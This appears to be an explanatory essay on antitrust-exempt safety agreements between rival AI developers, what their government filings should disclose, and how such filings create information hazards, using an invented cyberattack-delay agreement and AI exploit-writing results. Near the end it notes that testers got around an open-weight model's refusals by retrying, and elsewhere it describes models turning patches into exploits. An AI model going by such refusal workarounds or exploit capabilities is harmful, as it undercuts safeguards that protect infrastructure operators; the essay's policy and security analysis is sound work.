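# Public disclosure of antitrust-exempt AI safety agreements and the risk of revealing dangerous information

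## Safety agreements between rival AI developers and why they would be filed

An antitrust-exempt AI safety agreement is an agreement between competing AI developers to reduce some danger from their models, which a statute exempts from the law against collusion. The developers might agree to delay a release until they have fixed a fault, or to keep one dangerous ability away from customers for some months. Competitors may not ordinarily agree to hold back products, so a legislature that wants to allow this has to write an exception. Such exceptions often require the companies to tell a government body, in writing, what they have agreed and why. It is hard to decide whether the public should see that document, because outsiders could use it to check that the companies are dealing with a real danger and not just avoiding competition, but attackers could use it to learn about the danger.

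The legal risk became concrete in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four firms in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). The subscribers object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company doing so by itself.

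### Why an agreement to wait can break the law

That distinction comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering their justification. Price-fixing is one, and so is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit what they make or sell. An agreement to delay or limit AI models (a "coordinated delay") looks much like an output restriction. The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead made this point in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), citing *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, in which the Supreme Court explained that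 courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright because they are so likely to harm competition.

The form of the arrangement matters a great deal. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, went through four versions of it:

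- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause, they risk per se condemnation.
- If each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails, they have a better argument for the rule of reason. One company's failed test still cuts another company's output, though.
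- If a law orders the pause, obeying it is no violation.

Felstead adds that the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. Commitments, notices to the other parties, verification and penalties for cheating are all evidence for a plaintiff.

A good motive may not protect the parties either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". How far that reasoning applies to AI is uncertain. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by a failed test, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But the companies would have to litigate to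 find out. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect treble damages, or three times the actual loss.

### What an exemption does, and why it comes with a filing

An antitrust exemption is a statutory rule under which conduct that meets set conditions either does not violate antitrust law or carries reduced liability. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, companies can exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives weaker protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the joint research ventures it covers, and a venture that has filed a notice pays only actual damages if it loses. *How Antitrust Can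 Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the NCRPA expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a coordinated delay. A bill now before Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or Collaboration Act, would protect one if the companies first send the Justice Department a written notice.

Such a notice, called a filing, is the written account of an agreement that the parties give to a government body to obtain or keep the protection. The fear of lawsuits ordinarily deters competitors from making illegal agreements, since any injured customer or rival may sue. An exempted agreement, meaning one that an exemption protects, carries less of that risk, and if the parties also keep it secret, nobody outside can tell whether they deserve the protection. Requiring a filing at least lets an official know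 that the agreement exists. It also puts the terms and the parties' reasons on record. Companies that filed for a delay of 120 days and then kept a product off the market for 200 would have trouble claiming that the exemption covered the last 80, and they could not invent a new safety reason once somebody had sued.

Many antitrust lawyers suspect that companies use safety as an excuse to limit competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI safety cooperation for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert, who opposed any exemption, recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Felstead wants Congress to protect some coordinated delays but shares some of this worry, and therefore proposes that the process be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

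### Public records and dangerous information

Once a federal agency holds a filing, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to it. Anyone can request an agency's records under FOIA without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. These include exemptions for classified national security information and companies' trade secrets. The exemptions from disclosure are separate from exemptions from antitrust law, though a single bill can contain both. FOIA does not apply to the records of Congress or the courts.

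Exemption 3, the most important one here, covers records that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. Congress can therefore exempt a whole class of documents from disclosure by putting a secrecy clause in the law that creates them. That law must leave the agency no discretion, set criteria for withholding, or name the types of material to withhold. If Congress passed it after 2009, it must also specifically cite the Exemption 3 paragraph. The Collaboration Act contains such a secrecy clause for notices of coordinated delay, which would make them confidential filings that the government receives but may not publish.

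The usual argument for secrecy of this kind is that publication would create an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Under this definition, a filing in an agency's locked cabinet is already a hazard if it might leak. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people but expressly left open how those harms compare with the benefits of the same knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

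### An invented agreement

Suppose that three competing developers, A, B and C, are each about to release a new model. In the last round of testing, each finds that its model greatly helps people attack industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment in power stations, waterworks and factories. With one of these models, someone with modest skills can do what used to take a team of specialists. The developers share their findings and agree to withhold this capability from customers for 120 days, so that equipment makers and utilities have time to repair the weaknesses. They also agree to share their methods for detecting users who try to access the capability, and to let an outside auditor check that all three comply.

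Companies have already taken similar steps individually. Anthropic at first gave only selected partners a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and they used it for defense. OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 in a similar way. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors gave input on the Collaboration Act, concludes that if several companies with comparable models coordinated such limits, the arrangement could resemble an output restraint. The auditor also has a real counterpart. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify its safety commitments, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had begun working with them.

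Suppose further that an exemption covers the agreement and that A, B and C have to file. Their filing has ten fields.

| Field | What A, B and C write |
|---|---|
| Parties | The three developers |
| Start and end dates | 1 March to 28 June 2027, which is 120 days |
| Restraint | No party will offer customers a model with the capability; each may sell a version that lacks it |
| Products affected | The three new models, by name, and anything built on them |
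| Risk category | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| Test evidence | Which attacks the models carried out, against what equipment, and how often they succeeded |
| Safeguards | How each developer blocks the capability, and the shared methods for detecting people who seek it |
| Verification method | Who the auditor is, what the auditor may inspect, and how often |
| Conditions for ending | The delay ends early if the equipment makers have fixed the listed weaknesses |
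| Effect on customers | Which customers must wait, what they lose, and whether prices change |

Many people would use this document, and they would need different parts of it. Lawyers and economists at the antitrust agency (the Justice Department's Antitrust Division or the FTC) would want to know whether the restraint is wider or longer than the danger calls for. Few of them could judge a test on industrial equipment, so they might need help from a technical agency, such as the one responsible for the security of critical infrastructure. Members of Congress would want to see how companies were using the exemption. If a customer sued and the developers relied on the exemption in their defense, a judge would have to decide whether it covered their conduct. A fourth developer, D, left out of the agreement, might suspect that the others were keeping useful detection methods to themselves or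 were about to set a standard that D could not meet. The public includes the customers who go without the product, the people whose water supply is at stake, and the journalists and researchers who might investigate on their behalf. Hostile actors, such as criminal groups and foreign intelligence services, can also read anything the public can.

If the agency published only the fields that look harmless (the parties, the dates, the restraint and the effect on customers), a reader would learn that three rivals had agreed to keep a product off the market for four months, which could also describe a cartel. To tell a safety agreement from a cartel, the reader would want to know whether the danger is real, whether the developers could have dealt with it sooner, whether someone is checking on them, and whether the delay will stop when the danger does. That information is in the unpublished fields,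 which cover the test evidence, the safeguards, the verification method and the conditions for ending the agreement.

These are often the worst fields to publish. An attacker could learn from detailed test evidence which equipment is weak and that a model can exploit it. A description of the detection methods would help the attacker avoid them. Even the conditions for ending would serve as a list of targets if they included weaknesses that equipment makers have yet to fix. But the auditor's name and the number of inspections would somewhat reassure a skeptical customer and be of very little use to someone trying to break into a waterworks.

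## What outsiders can do with a public filing

Suppose the agency publishes everything in A, B and C's filing except the test evidence and the details of the safeguards. A small security firm that waterworks hire to find weaknesses in their equipment would like to use the new models' skill with control systems. It learns from the filing in March that none of the three developers will sell that skill until the end of June. Without the filing, the firm would notice only that three suppliers lacked the same feature at the same time. Competitors often make the same choice independently, which is legal, and an antitrust plaintiff can have great trouble proving that they agreed to it, but here the developers have put their agreement on record themselves.

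The firm can then compare the restraint with the risk. A, B and C describe a danger to industrial equipment and are withholding one capability for 120 days, which seems to fit. If they had agreed to withhold the whole models, a hospital that wanted a better model for summarizing patient records would also have to wait, and the danger to industrial equipment would not explain why. People can see that mismatch without technical training. An agreement that the parties kept renewing, or one that also fixed the price of their older models, would look odd too.

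A customer who finds a mismatch can complain to the antitrust agency or a member of Congress, or sue, without having to prove that the danger is imaginary. Under the Collaboration Act, for example, the exemption is an affirmative defense, so the developers would bear the burden of proof, according to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill. They would have to present their test evidence in court, where a judge can keep it from the public.

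Developer D, the competitor outside the agreement, could also sell what the others are holding back. Economists usually welcome this kind of entry because it gives customers another source for a product that a cartel withholds. If A, B and C had withheld their whole models, D could offer one without the dangerous capability and take their business. But D could also offer the dangerous capability itself. The filing would then have revealed a market with no sellers, and the delay would fail. Entry is therefore a useful check only on restrictions that go further than the danger justifies.

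| Outsider | What they can do | What they need from the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Complain or sue | Parties, restraint, products, dates, risk category |
| Excluded developer | Complain, sue, or sell what the parties are withholding without good reason | The same, plus any terms for joining |
| Researcher or journalist | Compare many agreements and follow what happens to the market | Parties, restraint and dates, in a consistent form |

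Outsiders don't need the test evidence to question a filing. They can't tell from the other fields whether the danger is real, but they can find a reason to ask, and an official or a judge with access to the evidence can then check.

The four subscribers who sued the AI companies in September 2026 had much less information than this. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint includes Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and a statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that his company would not wait for one. It is hard to know from such remarks whether the companies agreed to anything specific. A filing with terms and dates would help the plaintiffs if the terms were too broad, and the companies if they were narrow.

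Outsiders can ask good questions even from a list of members. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, examined a coalition of companies working on AI security and noted that Google was a member while OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not. The criteria for membership were unclear, and a company in D's position would want to know them. According to the same article, OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it had feared did not follow the model's eventual release. Outsiders can compare a feared danger with what happened only if someone has recorded what the danger was supposed to be.

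### Safety as a reason to exclude competitors

Many people already doubt the AI companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration regards it as an attempt to shield themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies may be sincere, but other industries have used safety rules to keep rivals out.

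*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a 1980 vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings. For years most conduit had been steel. The vote belonged to the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting solely to vote no, and group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before trebling. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment.

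Someone who read only the published code would have learned that a fire safety body had declined to approve a new material, but not who had arranged the vote. The excluded rival had a motive to find that out. This is a reason to publish who sets an AI agreement's safety thresholds and who may join, as well as the thresholds' stated purpose. The filing may still be incomplete, because companies seeking an exemption will state their respectable motives and omit any others.

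### What economists learned from joint-venture notices

The best evidence of what outsiders can do with short filings comes from research joint ventures, in which companies share the costs and results of research. The *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, publishes a brief notice for ventures that file under the NCRPA or its 1984 predecessor. The U.S. Department of Justice's template, *Joint Venture Notice*, has blanks for the parties' names, locations and general area of activity, but not for restraints on competition or an end date.

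Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used these filings to ask whether rivals that do research together also stop competing for customers. They started with all 785 ventures registered from 1985 to 1999, which involved 5,755 businesses, and matched 1,013 of them to a database of company accounts. They had no data on prices or costs, so they looked at market shares. If partners use a venture to cut their costs, they can sell more and gain market share from companies outside it. If they use it to collude, they sell less to raise prices, outsiders pick up some of the lost sales, and the partners' share falls.

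The economists controlled for each company's previous market share, research spending and industry conditions to isolate the effect of joining. Good innovators might be more likely both to join ventures and to grow, so the economists also used past patents and company size to predict who would join. Companies in ventures without direct competitors gained about 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years, while the average change in ventures that included competitors was close to zero.

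That average hid a difference that only someone comparing many notices could find. Companies often belong to several ventures and meet different rivals in each. In 1999 the oil company Chevron met at most 5 of its 31 competitors in any single venture, but 9 of them across all its ventures. Companies with the largest networks of competitors lost about 2.8 points of market share, while those with small networks lost nothing. Duso and his coauthors estimated that collusion became likely once a network included more than 18% of a company's direct competitors, and 198 of the 678 companies in ventures with competitors passed that mark at some point. Large networks of companies that did not compete with one another gained market share, which counts against the explanation that large groups lose share because they are badly run. The published article, *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014), also concludes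 that large networks of direct competitors make collusion more likely and harm consumers.

Michelle Sovinsky studied the question using a change in how the Justice Department treats cartel members who confess. Under its leniency policy, the first company to report a cartel escapes criminal charges. In 1993 the department made this amnesty automatic if no investigation was already under way, and the following year it let individual employees confess on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Micron, for example, applied for leniency and avoided criminal fines for fixing the price of memory chips, while Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida paid more than $732 million. These companies had also worked together in research ventures.

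The new policy made collusion riskier but did not change the value of shared research, so companies that joined ventures only for the research should have kept joining as before. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, tested this prediction on ventures formed from 1986 to 2001, taking the members' names from the *Federal Register*. The probability of joining fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners. In an earlier version of the paper, Sovinsky and Helland estimated an average drop of 30%.

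The exact percentages deserve little weight. The estimate for telecommunications ranged from 20% to 94%, depending on how Sovinsky defined the market. She also warned that other events of the mid-1990s, such as the dot-com boom, may have affected the numbers. On the other hand, Congress extended the law to production ventures in 1993, which should have led more companies to file, not fewer. When she tried other dates for the policy change, the results suggested that companies had reacted to the actual dates.

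The two studies used different methods, and both point to some collusion even though the notices contain little information. But neither could identify a particular venture as a cartel. The economists knew who had met whom and roughly what for, but not what the partners had agreed or for how long. Companies do not file anything when a venture ends, so Sovinsky had to assume that each one ended in the year its last new member joined.

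Some findings about joint ventures are not damning. Banalestanol, Duso and colleagues found in *R&D Spillovers Through RJV Cooperation* that joint ventures reduce the harm companies suffer from competition in the product market. They also found that partners with similar technology spend less on research, possibly because they have stopped duplicating each other's work or because they feel less pressure to innovate.

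These methods would not transfer easily to a coordinated delay in AI. If A, B and C hold back a capability for 120 days and D does not, D will probably gain customers. The market-share test would then point to collusion even if the danger were real and the agreement narrow. The 18% threshold would not help, because in an industry of six companies or fewer, meeting a single competitor already exceeds it. Researchers would do better to use the restraint and the dates in the filing. They could check whether the lost sales were in the withheld product, and whether the developers began to compete for those customers again after 28 June.

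### Whether anyone reads the notices

A few motivated readers of the *Federal Register* are enough for a filing to be noticed, even though ordinary customers surely almost never read it. Duso and his coauthors counted 785 ventures, or about one new venture a week, which a trade reporter or a competitor's lawyer could easily follow. Agreements to delay AI models would presumably be much rarer and attract more attention.

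The collusion studies themselves give the skeptic a better argument. The companies in them had filed public notices, and if the economists are right, some colluded anyway. They seem to have feared the notices less than a confession by a partner, who would know what the notices left out. Research based on notices is also slow. Duso and his coauthors released their working paper more than a decade after the last of the ventures in their data had registered, whereas a four-month delay would end before most economists had obtained the data.

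An exemption can also give lawyers less reason to read the filings, because a lawyer who finds a harmful agreement can win less in court, or nothing. Private plaintiffs would therefore look mainly for agreements that the exemption no longer covered. They could find these much more easily if the notice included the restraint and the end date. The joint-venture notices included neither, so their record is weak evidence against fuller notices. It does suggest that publicity cannot replace whistleblowers or an agency that investigates.

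### How publicity can help companies collude

Publicity can also do harm. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged more than a quarter of the list price. Denmark's competition authority thought builders could bargain better if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants and publish them, plant by plant, about once a quarter. Within a year, average reported prices rose by 15 to 20%, while general inflation was 1 to 2%.

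*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examines four plants around Aarhus, where the sample covered nearly the whole market. The first figures were published in April 1994, and by July prices had risen by 20 to 25%. The plants' prices had differed from the average by as much as 30%, but by the end of the data the largest discounts had disappeared and prices were within about 2 to 4% of the average.

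Their explanation goes back to a 1964 paper by the economist George Stigler. Sellers who want to keep prices high have to know whether any of them is secretly charging less, because each can profit from doing that. Once the authority published the discounts, a plant that cut its price could expect its rivals to see the cut and respond, so it had less to gain from cutting. The sellers did not have to meet or agree on anything. They could trust the authority's figures because the figures came from invoices. Their own trade association could hardly have supplied figures as reliable, since a member who gave secret discounts would also have had reason to lie about them.

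Rising demand probably doesn't explain the price increase. Construction was recovering, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Even in 1987, when the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994, its plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Costs don't seem to explain it either, since cement had become cheaper and wages had barely changed. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants were already too far apart to compete much. Both differences fit the theory that publication raised prices.

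The evidence is still limited. It covers seven rounds of prices, the first from January 1994, and the authority refused to release its earlier data. There was no comparison region without published prices. But Albaek and his coauthors also cite two studies of American railways, which found that freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms. The Danish authority ended the experiment in December 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

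The market for the most capable AI models also has few sellers. A developer may rush a release because it fears that a competitor is about to launch something better. If developers publish their launch dates, that fear goes away. A safety agreement should remove it for dangerous capabilities, but removing it for everything else in the models slows improvement and reduces pressure on prices. Published thresholds could have a similar effect. If each developer had to state its latest test scores and the score at which it would stop, all of them could see how far ahead or behind they were and compete less hard.

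A, B and C already know the terms of their agreement, so of the four, only D learns anything from their publication. D could then decide to hold back its own model until 28 June and have four months without needing to rush. Since D would not have agreed to anything, it would probably not have violated the Sherman Act, and it would have nothing to file.

Public reports on compliance would matter more to the parties themselves. If the auditor announced every month that all three developers were keeping their promises, each could wait without worrying that the others were cheating, just as each concrete plant could charge more once it could see the others' discounts. This assurance makes the agreement safer if it covers only the dangerous capability, but helps hold a cartel together if the agreement is too broad.

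Much of the information that helps companies coordinate is of little use to a customer checking on them. The security firm needs to know the common restraint, but not each developer's future launch plans, prices or test scores. Publishing those later might not make them harmless, since the Danish prices were typically three months old when they appeared. Whether to publish the end date is a harder question, because customers need it to notice a delay that runs too long, but D can use it to time its own launch. It should probably be public anyway, since customers will ask their suppliers when the feature is coming and D can ask those customers.

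## How a filing can give away dangerous information

Hostile readers may learn things from a public filing that the parties never meant to reveal. Bostrom classified such risks partly by what is conveyed. Specific details, such as a working method of attack, create a data hazard. A general idea creates an idea hazard when a capable reader can work out the details from it. Pointing people to something dangerous but already public creates an attention hazard. A signaling hazard arises when an action can reveal something hidden about whoever takes it, as when three rivals suddenly agree to wait.

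### Showing others what is possible

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows how much a company can reveal even when it is careful. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model but offered it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by its researchers the same day, reports tests in which models tried to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. An earlier Anthropic model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and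 had a working exploit by morning.

The researchers withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws they found, because nobody had fixed them yet. For some of these, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. The hash reveals almost nothing about the document, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the computation and confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. The hash does not prove that the flaw is serious, or even real. Anthropic promised to publish each document after finishing the disclosure process with the software's maintainers, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to them.

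This largely avoided a data hazard, but it still revealed the idea. Bostrom points out that merely showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can lead others to attempt it. Readers of the April results learned that a model could write exploits reliably. They also learned that this skill had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from special training by Anthropic. A rival could conclude that it only had to keep improving its own models.

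If A, B and C stated in their filing that their models can attack industrial control systems, this would encourage other developers as the Mythos results did, though probably less, since people now expect such capabilities from new models.

### Revealing weaknesses, defenses and suspicions

Security details can show an attacker where to strike, even when they describe a repair. A software patch shows a skilled reader what was broken, and the flaw can still be exploited on any machine without the patch. In Anthropic's tests of how well AI models can turn patches into attacks, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built 8 exploits that took full control of the system. The research group Epoch AI later got similar results. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes that users had not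 yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The safeguards field of a filing carries the same risk, since attackers could use it to avoid detection. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this transferability, meaning that people can turn knowledge about defense into a better attack. Its example is Grover, a model researchers built to write fake news so they could learn to detect it. When the researchers filtered Grover's articles with their detector, the ones that passed were harder to catch afterwards. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

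Disclosing threat details can also alert attackers that they have been noticed. Suppose A, B and C had instead agreed to limit access because a Chinese company was copying their models by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The Collaboration Act covers this if the copying significantly threatens national security. Just Security cites a list of clues that developers could share to catch the copier, including account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. If the developers put their actual clues in a public filing, the copier would know which accounts to abandon and could guess which of its methods had escaped notice.

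A general warning reveals much less. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicized distillation campaigns against their models in 2026. The copiers learned that they had been detected, but not necessarily how, and the companies evidently thought that much was safe to reveal.

### What the existence of an agreement reveals

People can learn something from a filing even if the agency publishes only its title and date. Mythos is again an example. On 29 March 2026, nine days before the announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials about the model. The magazine *Fortune* had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post, which described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." Anyone who wanted to steal such a model then knew which company to break into. A notice that A, B and C had agreed to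 a cybersecurity delay would give thieves similar information about three companies.

The dates can also reveal a period of weakness. An attacker who reads that the delay ends on 28 June can infer that some equipment will remain vulnerable until about then, and may hurry to attack before it is fixed. Renewing the agreement suggests that repairs are late, while ending it early suggests that the equipment makers have released patches, which the attacker can study while utilities are still installing them.

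Keeping a filing secret can still signal that it contains something dangerous. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because enemies who notice it may conclude that the hidden information is worth having. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book about British intelligence that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If an agency usually publishes the risk category but leaves it out of one filing, readers have a reason to look harder at that agreement. Leaving the category out of every filing would reveal less.

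### Harmless facts that combine

Officials can also check every field, find each one harmless and still publish something dangerous. Suppose A, B and C's filing mentions only industrial control systems and the dates. In April a manufacturer releases an unusually large update for one type of pump controller. A town's public purchasing records show that its waterworks uses that controller. Someone who combines the three can infer that the controller probably has a weakness and that the waterworks is a place to exploit it. No single office reviewed all three documents before publication.

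AI models make this kind of combination easier, at least in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview, noted that it could chain minor bugs into serious exploits. A model that can do this with code can presumably also search public records for facts that fit together. An agency should therefore assume that attackers will compare each filing with earlier ones and with everything else that has been published.

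### A test for a single item

All of these harms are possible, but an official who has to decide about a particular item also needs a rough idea of their size. A simple estimate is:

*extra hazard = chance that a hostile actor learns the item only from the filing × added chance of harm if one does × size of the harm*

The official compares this with how much public scrutiny would add to what officials and judges could do with a confidential copy. The table works through two items from the invented filing. All the figures are made up for illustration.

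| | Risk category ("cyberattacks on critical infrastructure") | Method of attacking a named controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hostile actor learns it only from the filing | 2% | 50% |
| Added chance of a serious attack if one does | 0.1% | 5% |
| Size of the harm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Extra hazard | $20,000 | $25 million |
| Value of public scrutiny | $1 million | $100,000 |

Attackers already know that AI can help them hack infrastructure, so they would learn almost nothing from the category. Customers need it to judge whether the restraint fits the danger. Attackers would learn much more from the attack method, and publishing it would help customers little, because few could evaluate it and an official can check it for them in private. On these figures, the agency should publish the category and withhold the method. Both decisions would stay the same even if the figures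 were wrong by a factor of almost 50 for the category or 250 for the method.

With the same probabilities, publishing the category is no longer worthwhile if the possible harm exceeds $50 billion. A pandemic from an engineered virus could easily cause more harm than that, so the parties might have to describe such a risk more vaguely.

The first factor corresponds to what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, where an attacker would get the knowledge even without publication. They warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may already know the method, and a complete beginner may be unable to use it. Publication most helps the people in between, who can apply the method but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A model that writes exploits on request extends this zone to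 beginners, who can give it the description and have it write the exploit.

They also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone in a field reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest asking what decision one would want everyone in the field to make. An antitrust agency is well placed to take this advice because it can set one rule for all the filings it receives. But it can't set rules for foreign developers, such as those in Beijing, so it still has to estimate when they will catch up.

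### When defenders need the information

The people who run the waterworks also need to know about the danger, and secrecy may leave them unprepared. A, B and C can warn the equipment makers and large utilities privately, but they may overlook a small town or the security firm it hires. Mythos raised this problem too. The first partners got access in April, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) did not announce until August that the company was putting the model's successor into its security product and would soon put it into partners' defense tools.

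Defenders of openness can also point to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When an OpenAI model broke into its servers during a test in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports this along with a critic's reply that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both sides may be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and a small waterworks usually does not.

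According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether publication favors attack or defense depends on whether a good remedy exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. Programmers can often patch software within weeks, and many computers install the patch automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to make a building's master key from the key to a single room, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, building by building. Nuclear engineering is a worse case still, because plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker.

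Flaws in industrial control systems are probably harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software but easier to fix than flaws in locks. Their makers can write patches, but a utility may have to shut down a pump to install one. The attack method in A, B and C's filing would therefore help attackers for longer than an ordinary software flaw would.

Software researchers handle this problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, gives it up to 90 days to release a patch, and then publishes. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and publication lets other people learn what went wrong. A public filing that described an unrepaired flaw would skip the private stage.

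Some security researchers think AI has made the 90-day wait obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports Himanshu Anand's argument that the finder of a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has spotted it. If Anand is right, a long wait mainly protects attackers who have found the same flaw. But the speed of AI also makes publication more dangerous, because utilities have less time to install a patch before someone exploits the flaw. Both changes are reasons to tell defenders sooner and in private, not to print the method in the *Federal Register*.

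Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people, such as a faked voice that tricks an employee into sending money. People's habit of trusting a familiar voice can't be patched like a software flaw. Their conclusion applies less to models that attack software, which can be repaired, but it is still a good reason not to apply software engineers' disclosure customs to every kind of risk.

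### How long a secret is worth keeping

Secrecy achieves little if attackers already know the secret, and some security specialists thought this was true of Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one with early access to the model, who said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". Epoch AI's review of the public evidence partly supports this view. A security startup reported that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, after other AI tools had scanned their code.

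Writing exploits was different. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). By the test above, hostile actors could probably have learned elsewhere that AI can find flaws, but they could well have learned from Anthropic how good AI had become at exploiting them.

That second kind of secret lasts until other developers catch up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models in hacking. Once a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can block its misuse or withdraw it, as the developer of a closed model can. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months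 through most of 2025. One of the open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by retrying a few times. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months.

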